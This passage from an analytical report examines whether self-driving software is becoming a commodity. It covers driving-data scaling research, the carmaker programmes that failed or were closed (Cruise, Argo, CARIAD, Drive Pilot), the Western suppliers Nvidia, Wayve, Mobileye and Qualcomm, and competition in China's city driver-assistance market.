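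A latecomer could also collect a dataset like Waymo's without a huge fleet. A hundred test cars driving eight hours a day would record 447,000 hours in about 18 months. If each car and driver cost $50 an hour, the total would be roughly $22 million, a small part of the $1 billion or more that McKinsey estimated for developing and validating a Level 3 or 4 system.

Studies of end-to-end models have used less data. *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) used about 30,000 hours. In open-loop tests, path error closely followed a scaling law (correlation −0.963). In closed-loop tests, adding data eventually stopped improving the driving, and extra examples of rare situations helped more than ones chosen at random. Waymo's closed-loop result was more encouraging, possibly because its researchers made their models larger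 as they added data.

In *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025) trained a model that turns camera images directly into a path, using between 16 and 8,192 hours of data, and tested it in both open and closed loop. They then fitted several kinds of curve to estimate how much more data a given improvement would take. A carmaker would want that estimate before paying for more test cars. A newcomer could collect even the largest amount of data they used, since the same hundred cars would record 8,192 hours in under two weeks.

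The experiments in *DriveVLA-W0* are the most useful for separating the value of data from the value of method. Some of the researchers worked at Yinwang, a supplier of driving systems that grew out of Huawei's car business, and they had 70 million frames of driving video that nobody else could use. They trained two models, one based on Emu3 and the other on Qwen2.5-VL. Each learned either from the human's path alone or from the path plus a second task, predicting what the camera images would show. These were the average path errors, in metres, over three seconds:

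| Model and training | 70,000 frames | 700,000 frames | 70 million frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emu3, path only | 2.85 | 1.54 | 1.48 |
| Emu3, path and images | 2.75 | 1.60 | 1.06 |
| Qwen, path only | 3.15 | 1.42 | 1.11 |
| Qwen, path and images | 2.53 | 1.34 | 1.06 |

In the first row, the last hundredfold increase in data cut the error by only 4 percent. When the same model was also trained to predict images, that increase cut the error by 34 percent. Li and colleagues explain that a path is only a few numbers, too little for a large network to learn much from, while an image contains far more to predict. So a model can stop improving because of how it is trained, even when there is more to learn from the data.

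The Qwen model trained on 700,000 frames also had a lower path error than the path-only Emu3 model trained on 70 million, so here a better method helped more than having a hundred times as much data.

But methods spread between firms. Li and colleagues published their method and code, but not their 70 million frames. Once every firm uses a good method, the last three rows are the relevant comparison, and in those rows the hundredfold increase in data cut the error by between 21 and 34 percent. If each tenfold step contributed equally, a rival with a tenth of the data would have about 12 to 23 percent more path error. That is a real disadvantage, but hardly enough to keep a competitor out of driver assistance.

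Having little data can also lead a firm to choose the wrong design. Li and colleagues compared three ways of producing the final path. The one that scored best on a public dataset of about 100,000 frames came last on path error with 70 million, and the one that had scored worst came first, with a 35 percent lower collision rate. (The large test used only 100 scenarios, so the exact percentage could easily be off.)

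### Did Alpamayo run out of things to learn?

A result in Nvidia's paper looks even better for latecomers. Researchers trained a model on different numbers of video clips and had it propose six paths for the next six seconds. They measured how far the closest of the six was from the path the human driver took. With 100,000 clips the average error was 1.016 metres, after they stopped training early because the model had begun to memorise its examples. With 500,000 clips it was 0.880 metres, and quadrupling the data to two million clips reduced it by less than 1 percent, to 0.874 metres.

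The test can't support the general conclusion that a firm with half a million clips would have almost everything it needs. If each clip lasts 20 seconds, like Nvidia's raw recordings, that is under 2,800 hours of driving.

The model had only half a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). In a separate test on identical data, a model with seven billion had an 11 percent lower error. A small model may reach the limit of its capacity while there is still more to learn from the data.

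Nvidia also kept the number of training steps the same for every dataset. With two million clips, the model trained on each clip a quarter as often as with 500,000, and it might have kept improving if training had continued.

The shape of the curve also suggests that the model or the training schedule had reached its limit. When the scaling formula is fitted to the three results, the error falls steeply, with an exponent of about 1.9, then abruptly levels off at a floor of about 0.874 metres. The 12 to 23 percent penalty in Li and colleagues' results corresponds to an exponent of only 0.05 to 0.09, if there is no floor.

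The biggest problem is that an average can hide large improvements in rare cases. Suppose that one clip in 10,000 shows a child running into the road, and that more data cuts the error in the model's path by five metres in those clips. This could save lives, but the average error would fall by only half a millimetre, too little to show up in figures rounded to the nearest millimetre.

Nvidia's researchers concluded that more data consistently helps, and their full dataset for training and testing totals 80,000 hours. The results suggest that a small model learns ordinary driving quite quickly. That matters for driver assistance, but it is weak evidence of how many clips a driverless car needs.

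### Ways to need fewer miles

A firm without many cars can choose its data more carefully, create some of it in simulation, or let the software practise against itself.

Choosing training clips carefully works because so much driving is repetitive. *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems* (Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called MOSAIC, which first sorts the available clips into groups, for instance by city. It then uses short trial runs to estimate how quickly each group improves the model and how soon the benefit fades. Finally, it picks clips one at a time, always from the group with the largest expected gain. In one experiment, where clips from Las Vegas added little, MOSAIC started with Boston and Singapore, then moved to Pittsburgh as clips from the first two cities became less useful.

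MOSAIC used about 82 percent fewer clips to match the score from training on 4,000 randomly chosen ones. On a second dataset, which other researchers had already filtered for interesting driving, it used 42 percent fewer clips to match the result of training on the whole pool. These experiments were small, though. Four thousand ten-second clips are about 11 hours of driving, and the same saving may not hold at 400,000 hours.

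MOSAIC also needs a pool of clips to choose from. It reduces the cost of training, but someone still has to record every clip, including the ones it rejects. A firm with a large fleet can apply the same method to a much bigger pool. A latecomer would probably benefit most from using it to decide where to send its test cars next, since a few trial runs could show that another month of driving in Las Vegas would add little.

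Simulation can supply training examples that the cars never recorded. *SimScale* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt real streets as 3D scenes from recorded video. It moved the car off its recorded path, for example by letting it drift sideways in its lane, and a separate planner with perfect information about the scene drove on from there. It then generated what the car's cameras would have seen and added the results to the training data. Ordinary recordings contain few such examples because human drivers seldom get into these positions.

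Tian and colleagues kept the real data fixed at about 100,000 scenarios and added up to 237,000 simulated ones. On a benchmark of difficult situations, scored out of 100, one driving model's score rose from 38.3 to 46.9. On a broader test of everyday driving, no model gained more than 2.9 points. One older type of model started getting worse once it had as many simulated scenarios as real ones, apparently because it can represent only one good path where several exist. They have released their simulated data and code, so a newcomer can start from their results. But every simulated scenario began as a recording of a real street. The system can produce many versions of a near miss with a parked car, but it can't produce a hazard that nobody has recorded or thought to program.

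Self-play needs even less human driving. Copies of the same software drive every car in a simulation, and the software learns by trial and error as the copies interact. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, a 2025 paper from Apple, showed that software could learn to drive well through 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated driving, without any recordings of human drivers. But the simulator gave the software the exact position of everything around it, which no real car has.

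Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to camera images in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*. They first trained a small network by self-play, giving it exact positions as Apple had. They then trained a second network to copy the first one's driving using only pictures of a crude 3D world, in which cars are boxes and traffic lights are small spheres. Finally, they paired real photographs with box drawings of the same scenes and used these to retrain only the part of the second network that processes images.

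In a simulator built from real streets, the finished model scored 38.5, against 35.7 for the same kind of model trained to imitate people. It did worse in the most extreme scenarios (21.6 against 32.5). Rowe and colleagues say it tended to give way to aggressive cars and get stuck, while the imitation-trained model drove fast enough to escape them. When it crashed, the imitation-trained model was going 2.7 times as fast on average as the finished model was in its crashes.

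On a separate benchmark, self-play scored 50.1 and imitation scored 48.3, but imitation plus the simulated data from *SimScale* reached 54.7. Human driving data therefore still seems worth having, even for a firm with an excellent simulator. Rowe and colleagues' box world also has no debris, bad weather or difficult lighting, and its scenes start from recordings of real traffic.

### What can a newcomer download?

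*Alpamayo-R1* announced a plan to release the model, and around the turn of 2026 Nvidia published open weights for a version with ten billion parameters. Anyone may download these trained parameters, but the licence for that first release allowed only research, not commercial use. A carmaker could study the model and test ideas on it, but would need other terms from Nvidia to put it in a car. Nvidia has also released the simulator it used for testing and about 1,700 hours of driving data, roughly 2 percent of the 80,000 hours in the paper. A newcomer therefore gets a strong starting point, but not everything it would need to reproduce the model.

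Comma.ai is more generous with its code. Its driver-assistance software, openpilot, is open source, under a licence that allows commercial use. It now works on more than 300 car models, and an experimental mode is meant to stop for traffic lights and stop signs. A camera checks that the driver keeps watching the road. Openpilot is good evidence that a small company can build useful driver assistance, though not quite that it can do so without a fleet, because Comma's customers send back video from their own cars.

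Public datasets are large enough for research but small by industrial standards. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) report in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* that the Waymo Open Motion Dataset has more than 400,000 nine-second scenes. That is about 1,000 hours, less than 0.25% of what Waymo's own researchers used. Waymo also licenses the dataset only for non-commercial use. Tian and colleagues drew their real scenarios from nuPlan, which they describe as the largest public dataset of annotated driving.

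These resources make it much cheaper to get a prototype running and to train engineers. They can't give a firm a lead, since its competitors can download them too.

### A good score is not a product

A model can top a benchmark and still be far from good enough for a carmaker to sell. Nvidia tested Alpamayo-R1 in 75 difficult simulated scenarios of 20 seconds each. Training it to reason about its decisions reduced the share of scenarios in which it left the drivable area from 17 percent to 11 percent. This is a clear research improvement, but no passenger would accept a car that left the road in one out of nine difficult situations. Nvidia also had the model drive a test car through city streets without human intervention. The drive showed that the model can run fast enough in a real car, but it was far too short to reveal a mistake that happens once in a million miles.

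High scores can also hide poor understanding. Jeon and colleagues examined the internal activity of several driving models to see where each predicted nearby vehicles would go. Models that drove well in simulation often registered the dangerous vehicle too late in near-collisions. When the researchers removed other cars at random, which should have made driving easier, the models drove worse. They had apparently learned to use surrounding traffic as a cue, even where it was irrelevant. More data helped them ignore distant cars, but they still had trouble picking out the dangerous one. Correcting a model's mistaken prediction often improved its planned path, so the weakness may be fixable.

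A product also has to work with a particular car's cameras, brakes and steering, in rain and with a dirty lens, on a computer the carmaker can afford. Nvidia measured Alpamayo-R1's 99-millisecond response time on a professional graphics card that few carmakers would put in a family car. A firm developing a driverless system must also gather evidence that the system is safe, which can take far more driving than training does.

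### What only a fleet will find

The best argument for a large fleet is that it encounters more rare events. If a mattress falls off a lorry directly ahead once in a million miles, a dataset of 5.6 million miles, like the one in Waymo's study, would contain five or six examples on average. A rival with a tenth as much data would have a 57 percent chance of having none. A million privately owned cars, each driving 10,000 miles a year, would encounter about 10,000 examples annually.

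Scaling curves for average path error don't capture this difference, and better data selection can't supply clips that no car has recorded. Simulation can produce thousands of versions of a rare event, such as a falling mattress, once an engineer has thought of it or a single car has recorded it. This is probably where simulation helps a latecomer most. But driverless cars will also meet hazards that nobody anticipated, and engineers can't simulate those in advance.

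A fleet also helps to find mistakes in the software it runs. Suppose a new version brakes for the shadow of a bridge. Recordings of human drivers can't reveal this mistake, because the humans didn't brake there. If enough cars run the new version, the mistake will show up within days, and the cars can upload only the moments when the driver took over instead of every mile.

Even so, ten thousand recordings of mattresses on the road are probably not much more useful than a thousand. A huge fleet's advantage over a large one should shrink for any particular hazard, but still grow for rarer hazards. How much those rarer hazards matter depends on whether a person or the software is driving. With driver assistance, the person is supposed to deal with the mattress, so a latecomer can start selling cars before its software has learned to handle one. Every car it sells then adds to its data. Nvidia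 and other suppliers can build a fleet this way through the carmakers that buy from them, if the contracts let them have the recordings.

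## What happened when carmakers built their own, and what do they buy now?

The experiments suggest that a latecomer can build decent driver assistance without a huge fleet. General Motors, Ford, Volkswagen and Uber had plenty of money and other advantages that few latecomers have. Together they spent well over $15 billion on their own self-driving technology, then closed most of the programmes or gave them away.

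A carmaker may have closed its self-driving project because the technology was too hard for anyone at the time, because it lacked patience or skill, or because it decided it could buy the same thing later for less. Only in the last case was it betting that self-driving would become a commodity, so the closures alone don't show that carmakers should buy.

### General Motors and Cruise

GM bought Cruise, a San Francisco start-up, in 2016 and had spent more than $10 billion on it by the end of 2024. In 2022 Cruise began charging passengers for driverless rides in San Francisco, and in August 2023 California allowed it to do so across the city at any hour.

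On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked but still struck her. The Cruise car's software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Three weeks later, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused the company of withholding part of the footage. Cruise later admitted giving federal investigators a false report. A law firm Cruise hired to investigate blamed poor leadership and hostility to regulators.

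GM stopped funding robotaxis in December 2024. It cited growing competition and the "considerable time and resources that would be needed to scale the business". Its chief executive, Mary Barra, said running a robotaxi fleet wasn't GM's core business. GM didn't say it expected to buy a driverless system from someone else.

Waymo was running a similar service in the same city and went on expanding, so the technology can't have been too hard for every company. A lack of patience seems to explain Cruise's failure better. Cruise lost about $2.7 billion in 2023, and after the crash it had to regain regulators' trust before it could earn anything. A lack of skill also played a part. The software made the mistake on the road, but managers did a lot of the damage by how they handled it.

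### Ford, Volkswagen and Argo AI

In 2016 Ford promised a driverless car for ride-hailing by 2021. The next year it pledged $1 billion to Argo AI, a Pittsburgh start-up whose founders had worked on self-driving at Google and Uber. Volkswagen joined in 2020, contributing $1 billion in cash and an Audi research unit that the partners valued at $1.6 billion. In May 2022 Argo began running cars without safety drivers in Miami and Austin, with its own employees as passengers.

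Argo closed five months later, after failing to find new investors. Ford wrote off $2.7 billion, and Volkswagen took a loss of about €1.9 billion. Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, said that profitable driverless cars at scale were "a long way off" and that "we won't necessarily have to create that technology ourselves." Volkswagen's chief executive, Oliver Blume, gave the vaguer reason that "focus and speed count".

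Farley's statement is the clearest example of a carmaker giving up on its own system partly because it expected to buy one. A company closing an expensive project has an obvious motive to say this, but Ford's actions were consistent with it. Ford hired about 550 of Argo's staff into a new subsidiary, Latitude AI, to work on hands-free and eyes-off driving for its own cars. These were products it could sell soon, and it left driverless systems to other companies.

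Four years later, Ford has not named a supplier for a driverless system. Its plan to buy one may still succeed.

### Uber's exit

Uber gave up even earlier. It opened its self-driving unit in Pittsburgh in 2015, largely by hiring robotics researchers from Carnegie Mellon University. The press estimated that Uber spent about $2.5 billion on the unit over the next five years. Its cars carried passengers from 2016, always with a safety driver.

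In March 2018 one of Uber's test cars killed Elaine Herzberg, who was wheeling a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash. The software labelled her a vehicle, then an unknown object, then a bicycle. With each new label it discarded the record of how she had been moving, so it never predicted that she would cross the car's path. The safety driver was looking at a phone. The investigators also criticised Uber's safety culture.

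By 2020 the pandemic had reduced demand for Uber's rides, and the company had promised investors a profit. That December Uber handed its self-driving unit to Aurora and invested $400 million in Aurora, effectively paying it to take the unit. In return Uber got about a quarter of Aurora and a plan to put Aurora's technology on its ride-hailing network.

Impatience explains the timing, but leaving was easier for Uber than for GM because Uber still had its riders and expected to get driverless cars from its partner, Aurora. Uber ended up getting its robotaxis from Waymo and others, while Aurora put its first driverless trucks into commercial service in Texas in 2025.

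In *German Carmakers Have Surrendered the Future*, Reigl draws a different lesson from these closures, arguing that American carmakers retreated from driverless cars but American technology companies did not. Uber is an exception, and so is Apple, which cancelled its car project in 2024 after about ten years. Waymo may instead have survived because its owner could afford to lose money for a very long time. It began as a Google project in 2009, and Google's advertising profits have been large enough to support it ever since.

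### What GM and Ford still make

GM and Ford both kept developing driver assistance. GM has sold Super Cruise, its hands-free motorway system, since 2017, and after closing its Cruise robotaxi business it moved the technology and many of the engineers to driver assistance. It plans to offer eyes-off driving on the electric Cadillac Escalade IQ in 2028, using software trained partly on Cruise's five million driverless miles. GM has chosen Nvidia's computers for its future cars but intends to write the driving software itself. Some of the $10 billion was therefore usefully spent, though a firm that wanted only better driver assistance could have developed it for far less.

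Ford is going further in this direction. Its hands-free system, BlueCruise, at first relied on vision chips from Mobileye. Axios' *Future of Mobility* (2026) reports that Ford now says developing automated driving in-house saves money, and that these savings let it put Level 3 on its coming entry-level electric cars. Farley added that the company's Level 4 strategy could be different, but wouldn't give details.

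In the same call, Farley spoke of getting access to intellectual property "that will eventually become commoditized". He was talking about overseas partnerships, not self-driving. In one of them, Ford is building two small electric cars on a Renault platform.

Ford makes its own driver-assistance system even though several suppliers already sell them, and it may buy self-driving technology, which hardly anybody sells. This can make sense because Ford sells around four million vehicles a year. If a fifth of them had a system that cost $1 billion to develop, the development cost over five years would be $250 per car, which could easily be less than a supplier's licence fee. Driver assistance also brings in money as soon as a car leaves the factory, whereas a robotaxi business can lose money for a decade first.

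### Volkswagen's two attempts

Volkswagen tried to do more than any of them. It set up CARIAD in 2020 to write a common operating system for all its brands, along with their entertainment and driver-assistance software. CARIAD lost more than €2 billion in each year from 2022 to 2024. Its problems delayed the electric Porsche Macan and the Audi Q6 e-tron by two years, and reorganising it led to a further charge of €400 million, according to heise online's *Cariad*.

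Blume has since described a move from making software to getting it through partnerships, mainly with Rivian and the Chinese carmaker Xpeng. Volkswagen disputes that it has largely stopped developing its own software. It told heise online that CARIAD would become a "slim unit" that still does a large share of the work in-house.

A lack of skill is the best explanation for CARIAD's first failure. The job was clearly possible, since Rivian, a far smaller company, had built a software architecture that Volkswagen wanted enough to promise over $5 billion. Volkswagen turned to buying only after its own work had gone wrong.

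The second attempt was narrower. From 2022, CARIAD and Bosch worked together on driver assistance with more than 1,000 specialists, and planned to sell the result to other carmakers too. They wanted to bring automated driving to cheaper cars and depend less on American suppliers such as Nvidia and Qualcomm, according to heise online's *Volkswagen and Bosch want to democratize autonomous driving*. Unnamed insiders told the newspaper Bild that the project had cost about €1.5 billion by June 2026 and that people inside Volkswagen considered the technology uncompetitive, especially for hands-free driving in cities, according to trend's *VW beendet Allianz mit Bosch für autonomes Fahren* (2026). Volkswagen confirmed within days that the alliance was over.

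The official account was more positive. *Bosch and CARIAD complete AI-based driving software stack for series production* (AutoTechInsight, 2026) reports that the two firms had completed their software, which supports functions up to Level 2, and planned to launch it in Volkswagen's small electric ID.EVERY1 in 2027. Both firms kept the rights to the software and data, and said they would continue developing the software separately. Both accounts can be true, because software can be good enough to keep a car in its lane on the motorway and still be far behind the best in a crowded city.

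Volkswagen had the scale to build its own system. It sells about nine million cars a year, so €1.5 billion spread over one year's sales is less than €170 per car. It probably had enough data too. AutoTechInsight reports that up to 1,500 vehicles, many belonging to logistics and leasing companies, recorded driving for the project. If a fleet that size drove eight hours a day, it could take less than six weeks to record as many hours as Waymo's study used.

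CARIAD's explanation to Bild was that the market and the technology for advanced assistance had developed differently than it first expected. This is plausible because end-to-end models replaced much hand-written code in those four years, so a plan drawn up in early 2022 could have been out of date well before the engineers finished. A carmaker that buys its system faces the same risk, but it can change suppliers without having to admit that its own engineers were on the wrong track.

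In October 2026 the magazine Der Spiegel reported that Volkswagen had picked Wayve, a London start-up, over Nvidia. Schwuchow's *Volkswagen* (2026) lists price and jobs among the reasons. Nvidia offered a complete system that would have needed little work from Volkswagen, and choosing it would have meant dismissing 1,000 of the 1,200 CARIAD employees in this field. Under the Wayve plan, CARIAD would fit Wayve's software to hardware that Volkswagen had developed with Bosch, according to 凤凰网's *消息称Wayve将为大众供应自动驾驶解决方案* (2026).

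Neither company had confirmed the deal when these reports appeared. If the reports are right, Volkswagen chose a less complete product partly to keep its engineers. That has a decent commercial argument too, because a carmaker with nobody who understands driving software can't judge a supplier's claims or manage a switch to another supplier. But that motive also makes the result of the contest weaker evidence of whose software is better.

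The arrangement was still changing later that month. Jakobi writes in *Audi übernimmt Leitung für autonomes Fahren im VW-Konzern* that Audi was due to take charge of the group's European driver-assistance work in November, and that Volkswagen had not officially confirmed that its passenger cars would combine Wayve's software with Nvidia's hardware.

### Mercedes had a system that worked

Mercedes did get its own system, Drive Pilot, onto the road. It was the first conditional system with an internationally valid approval. In December 2024 the German authorities cleared it for 95 km/h, but only in the right-hand motorway lane, behind another vehicle and above 4°C, according to Popa (2026) in *Mercedes-Benz is putting a British AI driver into its production cars*. In the US, it worked only on certain highways in California and Nevada, in clear daylight, at up to 40 mph. American customers had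 to buy the hardware and then pay $2,500 a year, according to TechSpot's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now*.

In September 2025 Mercedes's chief executive, Ola Källenius, said that the company was "at the front" of automated driving. Four months later it dropped Drive Pilot from the new S-Class and the electric EQS.

The official reason, according to Reigl, was that the lidar supplier Luminar had failed to meet its contract. Luminar filed for bankruptcy in December 2025. TechSpot puts more weight on the high cost and the small benefit to customers. Both probably mattered. Mercedes could have found another lidar supplier if enough people had wanted the feature, but few drivers will pay $2,500 a year for a system that lets them look away from the road only in heavy traffic and good weather.

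So Mercedes had the skill to get a Level 3 system certified, and nobody was yet offering it a better one to buy, but the system it built was too limited to be worth the price. WardsAuto reports that Mercedes engineers are now working on a Level 3 system for speeds up to 81 mph and on a driverless system, which is already on trial in an S-Class prototype in Abu Dhabi.

Mercedes now buys its ordinary driver-assistance software from Nvidia in the United States and Europe and from the start-up Momenta in China. In September 2026 it also signed a production agreement with Wayve, with the first cars due within two years. Jörg Burzer, Mercedes' chief technology officer, said the deal would take the technology to "a broader range of customers", which may mean cheaper models. But Musa (2026), in *Mercedes to bring Wayve AI Driver to consumer vehicles*, points out that the companies named no model,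 market or SAE level. Lambert (2026), in *Mercedes-Benz signs deal to put Wayve AI Driver in cars within 2 years*, counts Wayve's as the third driving system at Mercedes.

Reigl thinks Mercedes is making a serious mistake by relying on Nvidia. Carmakers have always bought parts, he says, but never the part that justified the price of the brand. He expects that by the 2030s the improvements that sell a Mercedes will mostly be in software, and that its rivals will be able to buy the same software. Mercedes will also have to pay the software's owner a licence fee on every car. If the partnership ended, Nvidia could easily find another carmaker to supply, but Mercedes couldn't easily develop the technology itself.

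The point about the brand is a good one, because a buyer might reasonably wonder why a Mercedes costs more than another car with the same driving software. The point about dependence is weaker, because Mercedes doesn't have to build its own replacement for Nvidia's system if it can buy one from Wayve. How much protection that gives depends on how many good suppliers there are and how hard it is to switch between them.

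### Who sells driving systems in the West?

Nvidia has the widest range. Its Hyperion platform is a standard set of computers and sensors that carmakers can combine with Nvidia's driving software or their own. Nvidia says the full software first appeared in the Mercedes CLA, a compact saloon. Soares writes that the version for the new S-Class runs an end-to-end model alongside older, separately programmed software.

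Volvo extended its partnership with Nvidia on 16 October 2026 (Vimal, 2026, *Volvo Cars extends Nvidia automated driving partnership*). It is adopting Hyperion and Nvidia's newer Alpamayo software for future cars that can drive door to door on complicated routes. This is a significant change because Volvo, which already used Nvidia's computers, had its own subsidiary, Zenseact, to write driving software.

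The ride-hailing company Bolt plans to use Alpamayo in at least 25,000 Lucid robotaxis across Europe, and will start by collecting data in Madrid in 2027 if regulators agree. Potter's *Volvo, Mercedes And VW Turn To Nvidia For European Self-Driving Push* lists several more European projects for robotaxis, vans and lorries. None of the listed projects was running as a full commercial service in October 2026.

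Wayve sells only software. Its end-to-end model doesn't need detailed street maps, and the company says the model can drive in cities it hasn't seen before. Nissan signed a production agreement in 2025 and expects its first cars with the software from 2027, according to Business Chief's *What Wayve’s $8.6B Valuation Tells Automotive Leaders*. Stellantis, which owns Peugeot, Fiat and Jeep, has an agreement with Wayve for Level 2 assistance. It has also signed a memorandum with Wayve and Uber about robotaxis, which Just Auto notes isn't binding. Wayve's deal with Mercedes was its third production deal for private cars in nine months. But no car with Wayve's software will be on sale before 2027, according to a funding statement published by the pension fund OTPP.

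Mobileye has worked on driver assistance for longer than the other three, and its products are in by far the most cars. Its main product is a chip with software that recognises lanes, vehicles and pedestrians. It also sells complete systems, and in 2024 it announced that Porsche, Audi, Bentley and Lamborghini would use its more advanced ones.

Volkswagen's plans for Mobileye are unclear. Herger (2026), in *Wayve In, Mobileye Out?*, read Der Spiegel as saying that Volkswagen would replace Mobileye with Wayve, but heise online (2026) and Schwuchow both say the losing bidder was Nvidia. Volkswagen is probably making two separate decisions, because the Wayve contract seems to be for assistance in private cars, while Mobileye's best-known work for Volkswagen is the driverless system in the ID. Buzz van, which the subsidiary MOIA wants to run as a robotaxi. Herger also thinks Wayve's approach suits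 private cars better. But Mobileye's position in the van doesn't look secure either, because in October Volkswagen's commercial vehicle division showed an autonomous ID. Buzz built on Nvidia's Hyperion.

Qualcomm, best known for phone chips, developed its driving software with BMW and also offers it to other carmakers. The software first appeared in the electric iX3. CleanTechnica (2026) reports that BMW has decided to replace its own Level 3 system in the 7 Series with the iX3's assistance package. In China, BMW works with Momenta.

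| Supplier | In cars that people can buy | Announced or reported |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia (computers, with or without software) | Mercedes CLA | Future Volvos; Level 3 and 4 systems for Mercedes; Bolt's robotaxis |
| Wayve (software) | None yet | Nissan from 2027; Mercedes by late 2028; Stellantis; Volkswagen, according to press reports |
| Mobileye (chips and complete systems) | Basic assistance in cars from most large carmakers | Advanced systems for Audi, Porsche and others |
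| Qualcomm (computers and software) | BMW iX3 | BMW 7 Series |

The right-hand column is much fuller than the middle one. A list of partnerships makes the market look more mature than it is, because many announced systems never reach customers in the form first planned, as Volkswagen's history with Argo, CARIAD and Bosch shows.

### How close is this to a commodity?

Carmakers clearly have enough suppliers of self-driving technology to choose from. More than ten took part when Volkswagen held demonstrations in a large city in southern Germany, ifeng.com (凤凰网) reports. That is more competition than a carmaker can expect among suppliers of anti-lock brakes. Research costs may still drive some of the self-driving suppliers out of the market.

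The evidence on quality, however, suggests that driving systems are not yet interchangeable. Volkswagen reportedly judged that four years of joint work with Bosch, one of the world's largest and most experienced car suppliers, had left it well behind the competition. Schwuchow also mentions a dispute inside the group over how good the technology has to be, because customers expect more of an Audi than of a cheaper car. Nobody publishes a comparison of these systems in the same cars on the same roads, so outsiders can't tell whether Wayve's and Nvidia's are similar enough that most buyers wouldn't mind which one they got.

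A carmaker can use two or more systems. Mercedes will have three, BMW has two, and Audi uses both Momenta and Huawei in China alone. But most of these carmakers' arrangements assign each system to different regions or types of car, so a contract with Momenta for China doesn't help Mercedes much if Nvidia raises its prices in Germany. Wayve might help if Mercedes can use it in the same kind of car and the same country as Nvidia's system, but the companies haven't said whether Mercedes will do so.

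A carmaker can add a second supplier more easily when it controls the layers around the self-driving software. Lambert reports that the Wayve deal involved connecting Wayve's model to Mercedes' own hardware, operating system (MB.OS) and map interfaces. Mercedes should find the next supplier easier to connect because it has already done that work once. The reported Volkswagen plan also separates the layers, with Wayve writing the software and Nvidia possibly supplying the chips. A carmaker that buys everything from one firm avoids this integration work at first, but will have more of it to do if it later switches suppliers.

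Switching still takes a long time. Nissan will need about two years to get from a signed agreement to cars in showrooms, and Mercedes has allowed the same. Engineers have to train the software on the new camera positions and check how it handles the car's brakes and steering before regulators see it.

Tesla was in more of a hurry when it broke with Mobileye in 2016. That October it began selling cars with its own software, and at first they lacked features that the older Mobileye-based cars had, including automatic emergency braking. Tesla took months to restore them. Two years is roughly how long a carmaker needs to change the supplier of any complicated part between models, so driving software isn't unusually hard to replace. Still, a supplier could raise its prices for a while without losing the customer, because switching takes time.

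Price is the hardest test to apply, because carmakers and suppliers keep their prices secret. Drive Pilot's $2,500 a year was the retail price of Mercedes' own system. For the newer software, the best evidence of price competition is the report that Nvidia lost the Volkswagen contract partly because Wayve was cheaper. That report relies on unnamed insiders and gives no figures.

Mobileye publishes accounts, so its basic product is easier to judge. In 2024 it shipped about 29 million chips, which help cars brake to avoid collisions, and had revenue of about $1.65 billion, or less than $60 per chip. Yet its gross margin was about two-thirds, excluding accounting charges from its takeover by Intel. It spent about $1 billion, most of its revenue, on research and made a loss. A cheap part in nearly every make of car can still keep a high gross margin if few firms can afford to develop a rival.

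Investors seem to expect Wayve to earn good margins too. They valued it at $8.6 billion in February 2026, before private buyers could get its software in a car. But some of them had other reasons to invest. Nvidia and Uber both gain when driving software is cheap. For Mercedes, Nissan and Stellantis, the shares are partly insurance. If Wayve comes to dominate car software the way Microsoft dominated PC software, these carmakers will get back a little of what they pay it.

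## What does China's driver-assistance market show about prices?

Car buyers in China can already choose among several competing driving systems at a wide range of prices, while most of the newer systems in Europe and the United States exist only in contracts and announcements. If self-driving is becoming a commodity anywhere, the signs should appear first in China.

City driver assistance, which the Chinese industry calls city NOA ("navigate on autopilot"), is the most useful product to follow. Carmakers sold 2.888 million new cars with it in the first nine months of 2026, according to industry-association figures in 证券时报's *中汽协数据：2026年前三季度Momenta城市NOA搭载量持续领跑*.

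### Many sellers, and no agreed ranking

Momenta sells driving software that carmakers offer under their own names. *两大权威城市NOA行业数据出炉，Momenta持续领跑* (上海热线, 2026) reports that Momenta works with 26 carmakers and has delivered systems for more than 130 models. Huawei sells anything from single components to a complete system, and for some brands it also helps design and sell the car. Horizon Robotics makes chips and licenses software to go with them.

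Smaller suppliers can build on Horizon's chips. QCraft, for example, runs city driver assistance on a single Horizon chip in cars that cost 100,000 to 200,000 yuan (about $14,000 to $28,000), according to *Nine models launch in succession as QCraft brings urban NOA* (2026) from Gasgoo, a Chinese car-industry news service. Another supplier, DeepRoute.ai, concentrates on a few car models that sell in large numbers.

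Momenta's market share depends on what one counts. Gasgoo put it at 3.0 percent of all systems dedicated to driving, including simple ones, in January and February 2026, far behind Bosch's 13.9 percent. For city driver assistance alone, IT之家's *华为第一，元戎第二，Momenta 第三* (2026) gives Momenta 14.3 percent of the cars equipped in August, just behind Huawei (16.0 percent) and DeepRoute (14.5 percent). 上海热线 reports a third ranking, for January to September, that puts Momenta first with 632,200 cars, ahead of Huawei (465,000) and the phone maker Xiaomi (286,700). Momenta's total would be about 22 percent of the industry association's. The consultancy CIC put Momenta's share at 65 percent for the year to February 2026, counting only city systems from outside suppliers, according to 金融界's *机构：Momenta在第三方城市NOA供应商市场份额达65%* (2026).

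Some of these figures are hard to reconcile. The August ranking lists Momenta's technology in 61,300 cars, while the industry association's September figure is nearly 120,000, more than the second- and third-placed firms combined. Sales probably didn't double in a month. Momenta's nine-month total includes a simpler commuting function, which may explain part of the gap if the September figure includes it too. It doesn't explain why DeepRoute, second in August with 62,100 cars, is missing from September's list of leaders, which includes firms with just over 30,000. The articles also read like publicity, one for DeepRoute and the others for Momenta.

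By any of these counts, a Chinese carmaker can choose from at least half a dozen suppliers, so the market has enough sellers to pass the test. A supplier's rank can also change quickly. DeepRoute was only eighth in January, when it equipped 17,600 cars.

### Why most carmakers buy and a few don't

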